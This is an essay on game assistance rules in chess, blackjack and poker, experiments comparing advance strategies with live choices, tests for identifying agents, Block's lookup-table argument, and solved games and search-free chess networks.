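The chess website Lichess has rules that depend on the kind of game and the opponent. Lichess' *Fair Play* allows players to consult an opening book in correspondence chess, where they can take days over a move, but not in a real-time game. They may not use a chess engine against another person in either kind of game. Against the site's own AI, they may use a book, an engine or another person's advice. So copying the same move from an engine is cheating against a human but allowed against the site's AI, where there is no human to deceive.

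Lichess does not let users have a program enter moves through the ordinary interface, even in games against the AI. In those games, a person may take every move from an engine but must enter each one by hand. The user may therefore delegate choosing the moves, but not making them.

Casinos commonly let blackjack customers consult a basic-strategy card at the table. They have little reason to object, since a customer who follows the card perfectly still loses money on average. The card doesn't harm the other customers either, because each plays against the casino.

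The Nevada Legislature's *Crimes and Liabilities Concerning Gaming*, in its April 2026 version, makes it a crime to use any "computerized, electronic, electrical or mechanical device", or any software, designed to gain an advantage at a casino game. This includes devices that keep track of the cards or analyse the strategy for playing or betting, unless they are part of an approved game or the state's gaming commission permits them. A first offence is a felony. A phone app that worked out the same advice as a printed strategy card might well count as such a device, but the law does not mention printed cards, and an ordinary one does not fit the description.

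Scott Burnham, a retired law professor who writes for the poker magazine Card Player, says the state adopted the rule because card counters were strapping computers to their legs. A card counter tracks which cards have been dealt and bets more when the remaining cards favour the player, which can turn the odds against the casino. Burnham therefore thinks the law is aimed at devices that predict what will happen from what has already happened, which a basic-strategy card does not do. On that reading, the rule protects the casino's advantage rather than a test of the customer's skill.

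Nevada law also does not treat all forbidden help as cheating. It defines cheating as altering the elements of chance, the method of selection or the criteria that determine things such as a game's result or its payments. A hidden computer that only gives advice alters none of these, which helps explain why the state needed a separate offence.

Poker players compete for one another's money, so outside help for one player can cost the others money. The help usually comes from a solver, a program that calculates strategies that are hard to exploit. In the main event of the 2016 World Series of Poker, a player took out a paper chart showing which hands to bet everything on when short of chips. The tournament director, Jack Effel, stopped the player from using it. Burnham could find no rule that clearly covered the case, and concluded that Effel must have relied on a general power to act in the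 tournament's best interests. By 2018 the rulebook prohibited charts and apps during a hand.

That rule did not prohibit help between hands. Jonathan Tamayo won the 2024 main event with advice from friends who had poker software on a laptop. Effel said none of them had broken the rules, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. The organisers then extended the ban to spectators and to any such assistance in the tournament room, including artificial intelligence. The rules of the Poker TDA (2026), a trade association for tournament organisers, now prohibit charts and strategy tools at the table, as well as strategy data from any other person or source. They also bar AI agents unless the tournament director authorises them.

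These rules rest on an older principle that poker players call "one player to a hand". In Card Player's *What's The Rule On Electronic Devices At The Poker Table?*, Burnham applies it to someone who receives advice by text message while playing. The opponents agreed to play against one person but now face two, or a person and a solver. The principle protects them from this, but it doesn't require players to invent their own strategies. Poker players study solver charts at home and play from memory, much as chess players do with openings.

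Online poker rooms differ on what reference material players may use during a game. PokerStars' *TPT reference guide* (2015) allowed charts during play if they were "basic in nature", and Red Star Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games* similarly bans reference material that goes beyond a basic level. According to *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters* (2025), GGPoker is stricter and prohibits all charts during play, along with any tool that lets people perform "beyond their natural ability". That phrase can't be taken literally, since hours of study with a solver would also do this. The workable part of the policy is its limit on what a player may consult during the game.

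Online rooms also have trouble proving that someone has broken these rules, because a player who has memorized a solver's strategy could make the same moves as one who has the solver open. Card Player reported that GGPoker consulted GTO Wizard, a company that runs a solver, before banning accounts that had probably received help during play. Because policies differ, the British regulator, the Gambling Commission, requires every gambling site to tell customers whether they may use outside software and which types are allowed. A customer who lets a program place their bets is still the one gambling, and the Commission's *RTS 16 use of third party software* also recommends warning such customers that others may take advantage of the program.

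All these rules concern what a player may use, not who is playing. The chess player with a forbidden phone loses the game, which makes sense as a penalty only if that person was playing it. Burnham worries that widespread use of charts "would turn live tournament players into bots". That is a reasonable complaint about how poker would change, but the people using the charts would still be the ones winning and losing the money.

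### Whether a strategy chosen in advance is the same

People who follow a strategy commit, at least loosely, to moves that somebody chose before the hand began. If people chose differently once they were in the situation, a written strategy would be a poor substitute for a player who decides during the game. Economists have studied whether this happens, since they often ask people in experiments for complete strategies.

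Battigalli (2024), in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method*, traces the strategy method to a 1967 paper by the economist Reinhard Selten. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide $10, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. With the direct-response method, the second person responds to an actual offer, such as $2. With the strategy method, they say in advance which offers they would accept, and the experimenter applies their answer to the offer they receive. This puts the normal form of game theory into practice, with the experimenter acting as the player's representative.

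Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The Strategy versus the Direct-Response Method*, surveyed 29 comparisons of the strategy method and the direct-response method. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. The clearest difference was that people punished less often when they stated their strategies in advance. But whenever a change to an experiment affected behaviour under the strategy method, it also affected behaviour under the direct-response method.

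The survey is fairly good news for experimenters, but it doesn't establish that the methods are equivalent. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, and 13 of the 29 comparisons found at least some sign of one. A natural explanation for the result on punishment is that it is easier to say calmly that one would accept $2 out of $10 than to accept it from someone who has just offered it. Battigalli notes that the strategy method is not valid for people whose preferences shift in this way during a game.

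In 2024, Lin and Palfrey found a problem that does not depend on emotion. They examined a theory in which the least sophisticated players choose at random and more sophisticated ones respond to the players below them. Battigalli illustrates their finding with a small game. Player 1 can take 2 points or give the turn to player 2. Player 2 then either stops or continues and, after continuing, chooses between *a* and *b*. If player 1 gives up the turn, player 1 gets 7 points when player 2 continues and chooses *a*, and nothing otherwise.

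Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to choose at random. If player 2 makes the two decisions one after the other, player 1 has a one in four chance of getting 7 points by giving up the turn. That is worth 1.75 points on average, so player 1 takes the 2 points instead. Now suppose the possible outcomes and payoffs stay the same, but player 2 picks one of three plans in advance: stop, continue and choose *a*, or continue and choose *b*. The chance of 7 points rises to one in three, which is worth about 2.33 points on average, so player 1 gives up the turn.

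Battigalli shows that the difference comes from shortening player 2's strategies. A complete strategy would also state whether player 2 would choose *a* or *b* after continuing, even if player 2 planned to stop. That makes four strategies instead of three, and the chance of 7 points goes back to one in four. So entries that would never be used can still affect what a player expects of an opponent. Lin and Palfrey also pointed to experiments on centipede games, which resemble the game of taking or leaving a growing pile of dollars. In those experiments, people behaved differently when they decided in advance when to take the money.

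These experiments provide more evidence about people who write strategies than about people who follow them. The participants wrote their own strategies and the experimenter carried them out, whereas a blackjack customer carries out a strategy that Baldwin and colleagues wrote. The survey gives some reason to think that people who write a card for themselves will often want to make the same moves when the time comes. It does not show how closely people stick to a card they got from someone else, and no result of this kind could settle whether following a card counts as playing.

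The findings on punishment suggest that a follower is most likely to abandon a strategy when they take an opponent's choice personally. A blackjack dealer has no choices to make, so the customer has little to take personally. In a bargaining game, someone whose strategy is to accept any offer might abandon it the first time an opponent offers them almost nothing.

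## Testing whether a system would change its strategy

A bargainer can drop a prepared strategy after an insulting offer without anyone else stepping in. A printed card cannot do that, and some researchers treat the ability as the mark of an agent. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy when its actions had different effects. A firm passes this test because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this idea.

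### The test step by step

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that tries to go right therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and one that tries to go left finds it 30%.

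The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each is paired with a second variable, called a mechanism, that determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the cheese's likely location.

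1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. If the cheese is probably on the left, the mouse goes left, so an arrow runs from the cheese's location to the policy. If the mouse is more likely to slip than not, it also goes left, so another arrow runs from the ice to the policy.
2. Check whether the system cares about a variable for its own sake, by cutting that variable off from everything it affects and repeating the change. If the mouse's position had no bearing on whether it found cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the ice. It cares about its position only as a means. Getting the cheese passes this check, because nothing in the model depends on it.
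3. Check whether the policy responds for the sake of its results, by cutting the choice off from everything it affects. A mouse whose choice made no difference to where it ended up would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at the policy end a decision and the variable at the other end a utility, meaning what the decision is for. If no arrow passes, the model contains no agent.

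The mouse has to know about each change before it settles on a policy. The experimenter can't tell the mouse that the cheese has moved, so they would have to run many trials under the new conditions until its behaviour settles.

The procedure provably gives the right answer under five assumptions, some of them demanding. One is that agents always choose the best available policy, which few card players do. Another is that no two separate agents share a goal. When a human and a robot have the same utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, and it would presumably do the same with two bridge partners.

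Critics have also questioned the division into ordinary variables and mechanisms. In the comments on *discovering agents*, the LessWrong forum post announcing the paper, Roman Leventov objected that it is risky to treat policies as fixed for the length of a game, because people can change their policy in response to a single event. Another commenter doubted that physical systems divide neatly into the two. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the division arises naturally when a game is repeated. In the counting game, the pile changes from turn to turn, while the rule about the last stick stays the same from game to game. His reply answers the second commenter better than it answers Leventov, since a person who sees halfway through a game that their strategy is failing may change it.

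### Changing the rules of the counting game

Suppose that taking the last stick in the counting game now loses. A player who still follows the card takes the remainder after dividing the pile by four, so the player takes two from the pile of ten and leaves eight. The opponent takes three and leaves five, the player takes one and leaves four, and the opponent takes three again. The player has to take the last stick and loses. The player could have won by taking one stick at the start.

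Suppose whoever takes the last stick still wins, but nobody may take more than two sticks at once. The player again takes two and leaves eight. If the opponent takes two, the player takes two from the remaining six, and the opponent can then take one and leave three. The card's entry for three is to take all three, which is no longer legal.

A short program can handle both changes if it receives the rules as input and works backwards from the end of the game. Let T be the set of permitted takes, which always includes 1. A pile is "won" if the player about to move can force a win, and "lost" if not.

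- A pile of 0 is lost if taking the last stick wins, because the opponent has just taken it. It is won if taking the last stick loses.
- A pile of n sticks is won if T contains a take t, no larger than n, for which the pile of n − t is lost. Otherwise it is lost.

The program takes the smallest number of sticks that leaves the opponent a lost pile, or one stick if no move does. For example, when whoever takes the last stick loses, a pile of 1 is lost because the player must take it. Piles of 2, 3 and 4 are won because the player can leave 1. A pile of 5 is lost because every move leaves the opponent a won pile. The table gives the program's moves under all three sets of rules.

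| Sticks in the pile | Original rules | Last stick loses | At most two sticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 (lost) | 1 (lost) |
| 8 | 1 (lost) | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 (lost) |
| 5 | 1 | 1 (lost) | 2 |
| 4 | 1 (lost) | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 (lost) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (lost) | 1 |

The column for the original rules is the old card. When the rules change so that taking the last stick loses, the program changes only the value of the empty pile, and seven of the ten moves change. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a similar example. An automated taxi that chooses its actions by considering its goal can learn that its brakes work less well in the rain, and all the relevant behaviour changes. If the taxi only has rules that link situations to actions, somebody has to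 rewrite many of them.

### The larger card

Anyone could print that table on a larger card. A person who looked up both the rules and the pile on it would handle both changes exactly as well as the program does. So if the program passes the test, the larger card does too, at least when a person or a simple machine applies it. But the larger card seems to be the same kind of thing as the old one, with two more columns.

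The full version of the test does not solve the problem. Suppose a referee decides who takes the last stick by tossing a coin, so that the players' earlier moves make no difference. A system that adapted in order to win would no longer have a reason to play differently depending on whether the last stick wins or loses. But the program has no input for the referee's coin, so it would keep switching between columns and fail the check in step 3, as would the larger card. Both would pass if the programmer added an input for the coin and the printer added a column to the card that reads "take one" from top to bottom.

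The program can also be described as never changing its strategy, because it is a fixed function that assigns one take to every combination of rules and pile. In game theory, adding a chance move at the beginning to pick the rules combines the three small games into one larger game. The program and the larger card encode the same strategy for that game, so what looks like a change of strategy between the small games is a single strategy in the larger one.

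Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe any agent by an agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. Such a function can also describe a person who loses three games and then tries something new, because the three defeats are part of what the person has perceived. If the person sometimes acts at random, the function can give a probability for each action. *Intelligent Agents* adds that one could in principle write the function out as a table by trying every possible sequence of perceptions and recording what the agent does.

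People also compute fixed functions, so the fact that a program "only computes a fixed function" doesn't count against it. A lookup table and a reader who follows it could also pass the adaptation test, so passing shows little by itself unless we count the two together as an agent.

Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, which is a mathematical description, from the agent program, which runs in a physical system and produces the actions. This distinction answers the claim that a person is "really" a strategy, because a person has an agent function just as a falling stone has a trajectory. It does not separate the larger card from the recursive program, because a machine could run either. Their examples of agent programs include one that remembers everything it has perceived and looks up each action in a table. Russell and Norvig can use the term this broadly because they regard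 the idea of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems". They say one could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

Their objection to tables is practical. A table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. A taxi with one camera would need more than 10 to the power of 250 billion entries for an hour of driving. The counting game needs a far smaller table. With ten sticks, there are 512 sets of permitted takes that include taking one stick, and two possible rules for the last stick double that to 1,024 sets of rules. A complete table would have 10,240 entries, ten for each set of rules, and would fit in a booklet. The larger card is therefore a serious alternative to the program in small games. In chess it is only a thought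 experiment, because a machine that played well under many variants of the rules could not be looking up all its moves.

### Stating which changes count

One reply to the larger card is to ask which changes a system adapts to, rather than whether it adapts. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh recommended this in 1963. Even the old card adapts in one respect, since its move depends on what the opponent has left in the pile. The following table adds harder changes to the counting game.

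| Change | Old card | Three-column card | Recursive program | Person who knows the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last stick loses | fails | copes | copes | copes |
| Players may take one, three or four sticks | fails | fails | copes | copes, with some work |
| Players may not repeat the opponent's last take | fails | fails | fails | copes, with some work |
| The last stick loses, but nobody announces it | fails | fails | fails | probably copes after a few defeats |

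The ban on repeating a take defeats the program because the program tracks only the pile. If it takes two from ten and the opponent takes two from eight, its next move is to take two from six, which the new rule forbids. The unannounced change defeats it for a different reason. The program can compute how to play under a new rule, but only after somebody else notices the rule and types it in. A person who loses under the new rule and sees the opponent collect the winnings can notice it unaided.

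The same approach works for animals. *Intelligent Agents* describes the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to the entrance of its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. It will do this dozens of times. The wasp adjusts to the caterpillar's new position but doesn't change its plan when the plan keeps failing.

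This reply lets whoever states the range of changes rig the result. If the range consists of the three sets of rules in the printed table, the larger card does as well as the program. The examiner can prevent this by choosing the changes after the system is finished and not telling its builder what they will be. Some table would still pass for any finite list of changes, but nobody is likely to have printed it unless they foresaw the list. In the counting game a builder could foresee all 1,024 sets of rules, so the examiner would have to make changes outside that set, perhaps by using a game with two piles.

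Testing a wide range of changes also makes the results more informative. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives the example of a doctor whose patients have diseases that the observer cannot see. The observer can cure one disease, see how the doctor's treatment policy adapts, and work out from this how common the diseases are and how one affects another. In simulations this worked well even when the agents adapted imperfectly. A system that responds well to many changes must therefore contain a lot of information about how its surroundings work. This is also true of a large enough table, since someone could reconstruct many of the rules of the counting game from the booklet's entries.

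### Judging from the moves alone

A few years before the adaptation test, some of Kenton's colleagues at DeepMind had proposed a way of identifying agents without changing anything. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's observation that one can predict a system either from its mechanism or from its supposed goals. They call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a goal that it pursues fairly well. They then calculate which kind of description better explains the system's behaviour. If A is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the observed moves, and D is the probability that the device descriptions assign to them, then, starting from even odds,

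P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

They tried this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices were rules that chose the next step based on the previous step and whatever was directly ahead. Each possible agent was trying to reach one of the balloons. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by roughly 940 to one. It still favoured an agent when the object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because a simple rule was very unlikely to get the object there at all.

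Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of this method. The first is that it reveals little about a system with only a few possible behaviours, because a bare list of them is already short. For the old card in the counting game, for example, "take the remainder after dividing by four" is about as short as "try to take the last stick", so neither description has much advantage. The second is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent.

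The two approaches disagree about trained networks. Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that can propose a move without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short, so they think there is a strong case for describing the network in terms of goals. Under Kenton's test, the network is generally not an agent once its training has stopped, because it would propose the same moves even if the aim of Go changed.

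Neither approach can distinguish the program for the counting game from a complete booklet of its moves. Both give the same move in every situation the booklet covers, so any method based only on moves must score them the same. Any difference between them is in how the moves are produced.

### Asking how the change comes about

The central distinction in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) is between systems that execute a policy and systems that generate one. Foster's example of the first is a Kubernetes operator, a program that compares the state of a group of computers with the state its developers want and applies known corrections when they differ. It may run for months without human help, but its developers set its policy before it started. Foster describes an agent as a system that works out a course of action while running, after someone has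 given it a goal.

Foster presents this as a continuum from fixed procedures through parameterized policies and planners to open-ended policy generation. The old card for the counting game is a fixed procedure. The three-column card is a parameterized policy, with the rules as the parameter, and the recursive program is a simple planner. Systems built on large language models are at the far end and can work with tools and situations that nobody modelled in advance. The recursive program falls short of that because its programmer had already decided that only the pile, the permitted takes and the rule about the last stick would matter, and Foster considers deciding what matters part of an agent's job.

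Foster's definition requires an agent to have a goal, a policy generator, a memory that persists between interactions, and a set of possible observations and actions. It is stricter than most definitions, excluding language models that keep nothing between conversations and robots that follow a set path.

Foster concedes that a language model is a fixed function while it is running, so the distinction cannot depend on an agent not being a function. Foster also writes that an agent generates a course of action that did not exist before it received the goal. In one sense it did exist, because a strategy is a function whether or not anyone has written it down. But nobody had worked out the moves and recorded them, so nobody could have inspected them beforehand. Foster is most interested in the consequence for engineers, who can check a fixed policy before using it but, with a policy generator,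 can check only the generator.

This does mark a real difference between the program and the booklet. Somebody worked out every entry in the booklet before the game, whereas the program works out its own moves when it receives the rules. *Intelligent Agents* has a related idea of autonomy, which a system lacks to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions. The booklet relies on its designer for every move, while the program relies on its designer for the method and on someone to type in the rules.

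But something can be an agent without calculating its moves as it plays. A person who worked out the counting game years ago and now plays it from memory is still an agent. The person differs from the booklet because they could work out the moves again if the rules changed. How a system produces its moves matters mainly as evidence of what it would do under changes that nobody has tried yet, so this reply depends on the previous one. It also requires examining the system's inner workings, because the moves may look the same whether or not the system calculates them as it plays.

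*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes this point further, objecting that Kenton's approach, among others, models agents from the outside, and that predicting what a system will do does not explain what causes it to act. This is only partly fair to the adaptation test, which goes beyond prediction by intervening and observing the effect. But the test shows only that the policy changed when the rules did, not what inside the system changed it. The paper also requires agents to determine their own goals or norms, which the counting-game program clearly does not do, since it gets its goal from whoever types in the rules.

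### Choosing the boundary

The result of the test also depends on how much one includes in the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat attached to a heater that somebody has altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where a trained policy generally fails because it no longer changes, while the training process passes.

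If a casino started paying double for a total of exactly 20, the finished policy of the blackjack program in Sutton and Barto's textbook would stay the same. If the program were still learning from simulated hands under the new payments, it would gradually come to stand and draw differently. Thorp's card could not have responded to a change in the dealer's rule, but Baldwin and his colleagues could have worked out a new strategy on their desk calculators. Similarly, KataGo would change its strategy only if people retrained it.

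Kenton and colleagues admit that including the process that created a system may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. In the discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Everitt extended this to a spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex gets its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. Everitt contrasted both with what one might call "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

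"Inherits" is a risky word here because, if a thermostat and its designers pass the test together, it does not follow that the thermostat has some of their agency, any more than a letter has some of its author's. Leventov complained that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that a system combined with its own creation is a strange sort of object. Without some limit on what counts as part of the system, almost anything can also be made to pass. The rock in the pipe fails, but the rock and the plumber who picked it would pass, since the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. The result applies only to the whole system tested, so it is a mistake to test a network together with its training process and then call the network alone an agent.

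The modeller's choice of what to include also affects which part of the model looks like the decision. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermometer that somebody builds from a blueprint. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint looks like the decision and accuracy looks like its purpose. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer looks like the decision. If the modeller leaves out accuracy instead, the blueprint still looks like the decision, but its purpose appears to be producing a thermometer of that kind. All three models correctly describe the same events.

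Abel and colleagues generalise from cases like this, arguing that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without making four choices, together called a reference frame: where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as really having a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The choice about goals is necessary because almost anything can be said to have one. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be described as wanting the room at 20°. The choice about adapting raises the larger-card problem again. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the system has to respond differently to the same input.

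They call these choices arbitrary and say it is still unclear how to make them. That seems right in the abstract, but people usually have a reason for asking whether something would change its strategy, and that reason settles most of the choices. Suppose a gambler is about to play the counting game for money against the recursive program, and the house has just announced that nobody may repeat the opponent's last take. The gambler should treat the program alone as the system, because no programmer will step in before the game is over, and should bet against it. Someone planning to play the same program every week for a year should include the programmer in the system.

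## Inspecting how a program produces its moves

The recursive program calculates its moves in the counting game, while the complete booklet stores the same moves. A neural network trained on thousands of games might also make these moves, and even its makers may not know its method. Training could have produced something like the booklet, the remainder rule, the backward calculation, or a mix of narrow rules that happens to cover every pile up to ten.

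The method the machine uses to produce its moves affects what it would do with eleven sticks and who deserves credit for the moves, though it doesn't change how one should bet on the next game. The philosopher Ned Block argued that the method also affects whether good performance shows any intelligence.

### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) attacks the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. Block drew this view from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

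Block's counterexample relies on people being able to type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In it, a clever, well-funded team lists all the conversations in which at least one party's contributions are sensible, and stores them in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine continues this way for the whole hour.

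The machine has a sensible reply to everything, so it is intelligent on the view Block was attacking. Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and put it in.

One objection is that the intelligence of any machine people design could be credited to its designers. Block replied that an intelligent machine would presumably have general methods for learning and solving problems, so its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not the parents'. The string-searching machine only looks up replies that somebody has already worked out.

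Another objection is that Block was just redefining "intelligent". He answered with the case of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and so on. Onlookers take Jones for a genius until they learn that the moves came from the grandmasters, and they mean the same thing by "genius" before and after.

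Jones is also a good reason not to extend Block's conclusion about intelligence to playing. Jones has a seat at both boards, makes legal moves and can lose, so it would be odd to deny that Jones is playing chess, even though Jones contributes nothing to the quality of the moves. A machine with no intelligence could still be a player on the modest account of playing.

Block also doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do. He imagined Martians who behave like us but whose minds work very differently, and thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims that at least one kind of processing, looking up prepared answers, is not enough for intelligence. He admitted he could not say exactly what "richness" of processing the machine was missing.

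### The size of the table and where it came from

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, that gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, calculated that even a table limited to an 850-word vocabulary and conversations of twenty ten-word remarks would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries, too many to fit in the universe.

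Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is. That seems right, though the size a table would need to be still helps someone inspecting a real program to rule one out, as it did for chess.

Some defenders of the behavioural view wanted to define a system as intelligent only if it gave sensible replies without an explosive growth in the resources it needed. Block pointed out that they would then be conceding his main point, because intelligence would depend partly on what happens inside the system.

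Yudkowsky considered whether a giant lookup table could write philosophy papers about consciousness without being conscious. He set aside the problem of the table's size and asked where the table came from. A table that matched a human brain's every response would be enormously improbable, so something must explain why it contains those entries. The most likely explanation is that somebody computed them from a detailed model of a brain. Yudkowsky compared the table to a cellphone, which can emit talk about consciousness because a conscious person is at the other end.

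If somebody instead generated every possible table and picked out the humanlike one, then whatever did the picking explains the match. If the philosopher stipulates that the right table arose by pure chance, Yudkowsky answers that the philosopher picked it by specifying that table. He allows that a table that really did arise by chance would not be conscious.

This is the search for the selector again, and Yudkowsky and Block agree more than their examples suggest. Both attribute the quality of the replies to a process that finished before the conversation began. People also owe their abilities to parents, teachers and natural selection, so such an origin cannot by itself disqualify the table. It matters more whether the earlier process produced the individual answers or an ability to work answers out.

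### Comparing what would happen

Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, similarly distinguished two kinds of machine, which Daniel Dennett described in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 interview in Reason. A situation-action machine follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A", without access to the reasons for them. A choice machine predicts the results of different actions and chooses among them according to the value it assigns to each result.

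In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher defended the idea that machines can choose. He imagined a program that simulates a small world, where a creature can step one way and reach fruit or step the other way and fall off a cliff. The program determines everything that will happen there, but the creature still compares the two results and steps towards the fruit. Drescher called that comparison choosing. He argued that saying the creature doesn't really choose because the outcome was already settled is like saying a computer doesn't really add up a list of numbers because the total was already settled.

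The blackjack card is a wallet-sized list of moves, and Baldwin and colleagues made the comparisons behind it in advance. The recursive program makes a simple comparison on every turn. A large enough list could still reproduce all of the program's moves, which is the larger-card problem from the previous section, so Drescher's distinction has to be about the processing that produces the moves.

A creature near a cliff may work out what would happen if it stepped towards the edge, and as a result never take that step. A choice machine should therefore contain some trace of moves it considers but does not make, which an inspector can look for. Altering that trace should sometimes alter the move the machine makes.

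### Two solved games

Real programs often mix the two methods. A good example is checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The work began in 1989, stopped after 1996 because the problem was too hard for the computers of the time, and resumed in 2001.

One part of the program worked backwards from the end of the game. It solved every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. The resulting database holds 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. Another part searched forwards from the start for lines of play that led into the database. The team proved results for 19 openings and showed that it could ignore the rest of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

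Checkers is "weakly solved", meaning that people know the result from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. The program can get at least a draw against anyone, with either colour. The proof does not give the result of every possible position, or necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders.

Most of this strategy is not written down. The stored part of the proof contains only about ten million positions, because saving every line down to the database would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a game runs past the stored part, the program searches again, for roughly two minutes, until it reaches the database. The database is enormous, but it lists results rather than moves. A program using it therefore has to look up the result of each permitted move and compare them, which is a small amount of choosing in Drescher's sense.

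In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues announced a solution to heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A good poker strategy has to be unpredictable, so their table gives a probability for each move at each information set. After they merged hands that differ only in their suits, about 1.4 × 10¹³ information sets remained. Their program played against itself repeatedly, shifting probability towards the moves that would have earned more. This took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores, and the compressed data filled about 11 terabytes.

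Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because the strategy is slightly imperfect. An opponent who knew the whole strategy and countered it perfectly would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Someone who played poker for a lifetime could not reliably distinguish that gain from zero.

These tables complicate Block's argument. His programmers had thought of every reply, but nobody on either team had thought of more than a tiny fraction of the entries. They devised the methods, and a search or learning program produced the answers. If the skill in a stored answer belongs to whatever worked it out, then much of it belongs to a program, and Block's verdict that the table has the intelligence of a toaster doesn't apply to the program that filled it.

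### Chess networks that do not search

Since nobody can store a complete strategy for chess, programs usually search during the game. But in 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a chess program that does no explicit search. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. The largest version has 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It learned from ten million games that the chess engine Stockfish had annotated with scores. It reached a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess at blitz, a fast form of chess.

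The program gives each legal move a score and plays the one with the highest score. This looks like Drescher's comparison, but the scores could come from recognising patterns on the board without working out what each move would lead to. "No explicit search" means nobody wrote code to play moves out in advance. Training could still have produced something similar inside the network.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this in a transformer of similar design and strength, the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network takes in one position and gives a probability for every legal move, and they studied it without the engine's search. Its 109 million parameters are too few to hold a table of chess positions but enough to hold a great many rules of thumb, and they wanted to know whether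 it had learned anything besides these.

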